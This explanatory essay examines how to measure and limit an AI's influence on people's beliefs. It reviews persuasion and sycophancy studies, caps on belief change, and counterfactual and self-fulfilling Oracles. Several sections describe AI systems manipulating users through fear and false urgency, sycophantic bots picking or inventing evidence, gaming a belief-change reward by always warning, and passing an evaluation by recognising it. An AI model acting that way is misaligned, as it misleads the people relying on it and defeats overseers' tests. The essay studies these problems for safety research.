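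| Baseline | Belief under the baseline | Belief after the vivid reply | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 10% | 80% | 1.97 |
| A plain "unsafe" | 50% | 80% | 0.28 |
| The other possible answer, "safe" | 1.2% | 80% | 4.37 |

Comparing the reply with no answer measures the reply's whole effect. Comparing it with a plain answer isolates the effect of the story, which the developer could remove while keeping the warning. Comparing it with the answer "safe" shows how much the engineer's belief depends on which reply the AI picks, so this comparison matters most if the AI might be dishonest.

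The choice of baseline makes a large difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AI models tried to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on political issues. A conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with no persuasion, but by only 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. Against a strong baseline, an AI's influence can even look negative. In Akbulut and colleagues' food-supplement task, participants who talked to an AI without instructions to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their initial preference than those who read the cards. The study had no group that read nothing, so it can't show the AI's effect compared with no answer.

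### Informing and steering

Suppose one AI warns the engineer because inspection data point to a fault, and another warns her because its operator, a construction firm, wants the repair contract. If she trusts both equally, each warning scores 0.74 bits.

Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in their public policy experiments. In one version, they told the AI to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies in that version and 8.8% in the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, and appeals to fear or guilt went with less belief change. **An evaluator who saw only the changes in belief could not have told which version had instructions to manipulate.**

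An audit needs an outside standard to separate good influence from bad. One candidate is the deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. The organisers measure opinions before and after. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI change opinions in the same direction as these polls do.

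In their preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of them discussed an assigned policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and chatbot design.

About 44% of those who discussed policy reported that the conversation had changed their views. The average changes tended to match those in the polls, both on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). The changes among people who talked about travel showed no sign of a match, so neither thinking about the questions again nor simply using a chatbot explains the result. The six models had similar effects on opinions, although participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

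The match was only partial. The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the AI conversations did not narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear more often than people with opposing views would, but did not test this.

The benchmark is based on the assumption that deliberative polling is a legitimate way to change minds, so influence in the same direction is probably good. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose the briefing material, that the idea comes from Western liberal democracy, and that polls go out of date. An AI with better information could also move people the opposite way and score badly. The benchmark doesn't measure how an AI changes minds, so one that frightened people into the polls' conclusions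 would score as well as one that explained the arguments. This is one reason not to train models on the benchmark, and Hewitt and colleagues don't propose doing so.

### A cap on belief change

A developer who wants to limit an answer's influence can't wait for users to report their beliefs. The developer's software would have to predict each user's belief with and without the answer, and block the answer if the two predictions differ too much.

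Suppose the cap is 0.5 bits and the engineer starts at 10%. The reply "safe" scores 0.10 bits and passes, but "unsafe" scores 0.74 bits, so the software blocks it. Half of the AI's alarms about such bridges are correct, and the cap would suppress those along with the false ones. If the engineer started at 90%, the cap would instead block "safe" and pass "unsafe". **It protects whatever the recipient already believes, whether or not that belief is true.**

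The cap also fails if the engineer knows about it. When no reply arrives, she can infer that the software blocked an "unsafe" reply, and her belief rises to 50% anyway. To meet the cap, the system would have to make its alarms less informative, for example by replacing about 4% of its "safe" replies with false alarms. A warning would then raise her belief to only 42%, which scores 0.5 bits.

A penalty is a softer version of the cap. Suppose the engineer adopts whatever probability the AI reports, and the AI's training score is the expected accuracy of her new belief, measured in bits by the logarithmic score, minus the Bayesian surprise. If the evidence supports 50%, the AI scores highest by reporting about 27%. An engineer who closes bridges when the probability is above 30% would then leave this one open.

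Penalties also favour agreement, since the system is penalised much less for telling the engineer that the bridge is safe than for telling her that it isn't. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* makes the related point that rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged could stop people from changing their minds even when they want to.

Penalising only the gap between the user's final belief and the warranted one would be better. The plain warning would receive no penalty, and the vivid one would receive a penalty of 0.32 bits. But someone has to calculate the warranted belief, which requires knowing how reliable the AI's answer is. For hard questions, the best available estimate of that reliability may come from the AI itself, which is the system the penalty is supposed to control.

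### Small changes that escape a limit

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations in which every change in belief is small. In each of 100 rounds, a user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question and the bot replies with one piece of evidence. An impartial bot picks at random from the true evidence it has, while a sycophantic bot picks whatever evidence, true or invented, will most increase the user's belief in the opinion just stated. The user follows Bayes' rule but assumes the bot is impartial.

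Each piece of evidence is only 1.5 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so no single reply can score more than about 0.03 bits. But if the user receives 12 more pieces of evidence for a claim than against it, their belief in the claim rises from 50% to more than 99%. When the bot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. Restricting the bot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the bot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the bot might be sycophantic also helped only somewhat.

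*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a chatbot can make even a careful reasoner more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The chatbot selects evidence to fit the user's hypothesis, but the user treats that evidence as independent.

A cap of 0.5 bits per answer would allow all of these replies. A cap on the whole conversation would stop the user's belief at about 89%, but it would apply equally to someone whose belief was rising towards 90% for good reasons.

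A cap on each answer would also miss small changes across many users, such as the million savers who start a bank run when their estimate of the risk rises from 29.9% to 30.1%. A limit on the total wouldn't help, because any limit low enough to prevent the bank run would also block a weather forecast read by the same people. The savers' changes add up to only 14 bits, while a forecast that raises their probability of rain from 30% to 80% produces a total of about 770,000 bits.

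### Rewards for changing beliefs

A system that can predict how users will react can use its predictions to choose the most persuasive reply. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change, so the baseline was the other replies. This increased the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points on average, and that of commercial models by about 0.6 points. Software could use the same predictor to send the reply with the lowest predicted change instead.

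Information about the individual user helped less. Giving the AI a person's initial opinion and their reasons, and in some versions demographic details, added 0.43 points on average. But the newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025, and later ones may use such information better.

In theory, a reward for belief change could encourage good answers. If the engineer always knows exactly how reliable the AI is, the AI scores highest by never being wrong, averaging 0.47 bits per reply instead of 0.21. But if she keeps believing that the AI is right 90% of the time, whatever it does, it can score 0.74 bits per reply by always replying "unsafe". That is more than it could score by being perfectly accurate with an engineer who knew it was.

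The persuasion experiments support the same conclusion, since the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. AutoDiscovery's search for surprising results is less prone to this problem because the model has to change its belief in response to an experiment rather than to persuasive text.

One could instead reward improvements in accuracy by using Duersch and Catanach's signed score once the truth is known. An AI that always answered "unsafe" would then score −0.53 bits on average, because nine out of ten bridges are safe.

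### Accurate beliefs and unchanged values

In *Oracle AI*, Armstrong similarly proposed that the Oracle's goal be to make people's beliefs about a question as accurate as possible while leaving their values unchanged, or almost unchanged. He intended this for a contained Oracle that answers a single question, with many other safeguards.

The proposal addresses a dilemma about how to define a good answer. If answers only have to be accurate, the Oracle could list the positions of all the atoms in the bridge, which would be true but useless. If the goal depends on how people react, the Oracle has a reason to manipulate them. Scoring the accuracy of people's beliefs rules out useless answers, and holding their values fixed rules out some manipulation, such as persuading the engineer to care more about possible victims.

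The difficulty is telling beliefs and values apart. If the engineer learns that a school bus crosses the bridge every morning and starts to worry more about a collapse, it isn't obvious whether her values have changed or she has applied the same values to a new fact. Armstrong suspected that the distinction would be hard to draw because it would be so useful. One commenter questioned whether values are stable enough to hold fixed, and another pointed out that the brain doesn't assign a number to every possible state of the world. Armstrong replied that human values have covered only a very small part of the possible range. That would help an Oracle avoid drastic changes, but he conceded that small moral changes can have huge consequences.

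The proposal also doesn't specify how the Oracle makes the engineer's belief accurate. It could inform her about the world, or give an answer that changes the world to match her belief.

### Predictions that affect what they predict

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an Oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the Oracle announces 10%, money and effort drop and the chance really is 10%. Announcing 90% would likewise make the chance 90%. An announcement of 80% would also come true, though only precariously.

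All three answers are accurate once people have read them, but the logarithmic score rates 80% worse than the other two. The forecaster's average surprisal is 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%. An Oracle that tried to maximise its score would avoid 80% and have no preference between the startup's failure and its success. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) argues more generally that standard scoring rules encourage a predictor to push outcomes towards extremes if its predictions can affect them. This could happen unintentionally, for example if a model learned from historical data and then made predictions that people act on.

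Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual Oracle to remove this incentive. On rare, random occasions, which they call erasures, nobody sees the Oracle's answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the Oracle shuts down without a reward before people read the answer. Because the Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it.

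One test of the idea used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6 on its own, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the actual profit to 7.8. The only prediction that would come true after publication is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased before anyone saw them, but not when people saw them.

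This design suits warnings well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose a bridge has a 40% chance of collapsing this year if it stays open, and the engineer will close it if the forecast is above 30%. No forecast can be accurate after she reads it. If the forecast is above 30%, she closes the bridge and it can't collapse under traffic. If it is 30% or lower, the bridge stays open and the risk is 40%. The counterfactual Oracle reports 40%, and she closes the bridge. The drawback is that nobody sees the warning during an erasure.

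The counterfactual Oracle removes a reason to manipulate but doesn't limit the influence of its answers. If the engineer had put the risk of collapse at 0.2%, the forecast of 40% would have a Bayesian surprise of 2.6 bits.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests using the same method to estimate how manipulative a prediction could be. The Oracle makes one forecast assuming that nobody will see it and another without that assumption, and the difference indicates how much the prediction could affect events. For the company above, the forecasts would be 6 and 10.5. This method also uses a no-answer baseline, but it compares events rather than beliefs.

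The design has several weaknesses. Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it knows that its assumption is false. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should put the same question to a second Oracle, because the second one's answer could influence the world that the first is predicting. Rubi and Johannes, two AI safety researchers, doubt that users who need an answer would accept that restriction. They also describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual Oracle about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people read the other's, so the pair can still settle on a self-fulfilling prediction.

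Heitzig would let an Oracle influence people but not choose among self-fulfilling answers. A fixed rule would require it to report the smallest range that contains exactly the probabilities that could come about if readers acted on the range or any part of it. Suppose the startup's chance would be 30% with no answer, and repeated questioning would lead to a self-fulfilling answer of 10%. In simple cases like this, the range runs from 10% to 30%. The founder might object that this leaves out 90%, which was also achievable. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but the founder's range would then have to include both 10% and 90%, making it much less informative.

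*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice to separate software that follows explicit, audited criteria. If no answer would come true, that software can pick the one that comes closest. For the bridge, this would be 30%, which is only 10 points off the actual risk, but the bridge would stay open. The design also includes a guardrail that withholds answers likely to cause harm, and in this case safety would depend on that guardrail.

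### Does a large belief change make a system an agent?

Someone who looks up a mushroom in an encyclopedia and finds that it is deadly might change her belief by 10 bits, but nobody would call the encyclopedia an agent. A natural explanation is that the entry was not chosen for its effect on her. Many AI safety researchers think that what matters for AI systems is also whether they choose their answers for the effect on the user.

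*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The encyclopedia's mushroom entry would stay the same however readers reacted. The persuasive system that picked the best of 12 replies would pick different ones if different replies changed people's minds. It therefore fits the definition much better, although selecting replies this way added only a point or two to the change in opinion.

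Forecasts are harder to test, because an honest forecast of the startup's chances also depends on how investors will react to it and so affect the outcome. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish predicting the effects of an answer from choosing the answer for its effects. An evaluator could look for the difference by asking about facts that the answer can't change, such as whether a bridge is unsafe today. The evaluator would give the AI the same inspection data in every trial, but say in some trials that the engineer closes a bridge if the AI puts the chance that it's unsafe at 30% or more, and in others at 60% or more. If the AI's estimate changes with the threshold, it is probably choosing answers for their effects, though an AI that does this could still pass if it recognised the test.

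The main argument for focusing on choice is that serious harm usually requires many wrong answers that work together. Random errors would almost never work together like this, but a system that selects answers for their effects could reliably produce wrong answers that do. Bengio and colleagues therefore want training never to select a model for the consequences of its answers. They prove an upper limit on the probability that such training produces a dangerous model. The proof assumes that dangerous models are rare among those with similar training scores and that training doesn't happen to favour them. Nobody has yet shown that these assumptions hold for a real system.

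An answer can do great harm even if nobody chose it for its effects. A misprint that lists a deadly mushroom as edible can kill, and an honest forecast can start a bank run. Choosing answers for their effects can also be good, as when a teacher picks the example that will best correct a pupil's mistake. The choice may happen during training, because a developer who trains a model on users' approval selects for answers that please people, even if the finished model never predicts how anyone will react.

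The simulations by Chandra and colleagues give some support to both sides. They compared the sycophantic bot with one that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user believed. The random bot also made users almost certain of the false hypothesis, but it did so less often than the sycophantic bot at every level of sycophancy tested. The sycophantic bot chose each reply only to support what the user had just said, not to convince anyone of a particular claim.
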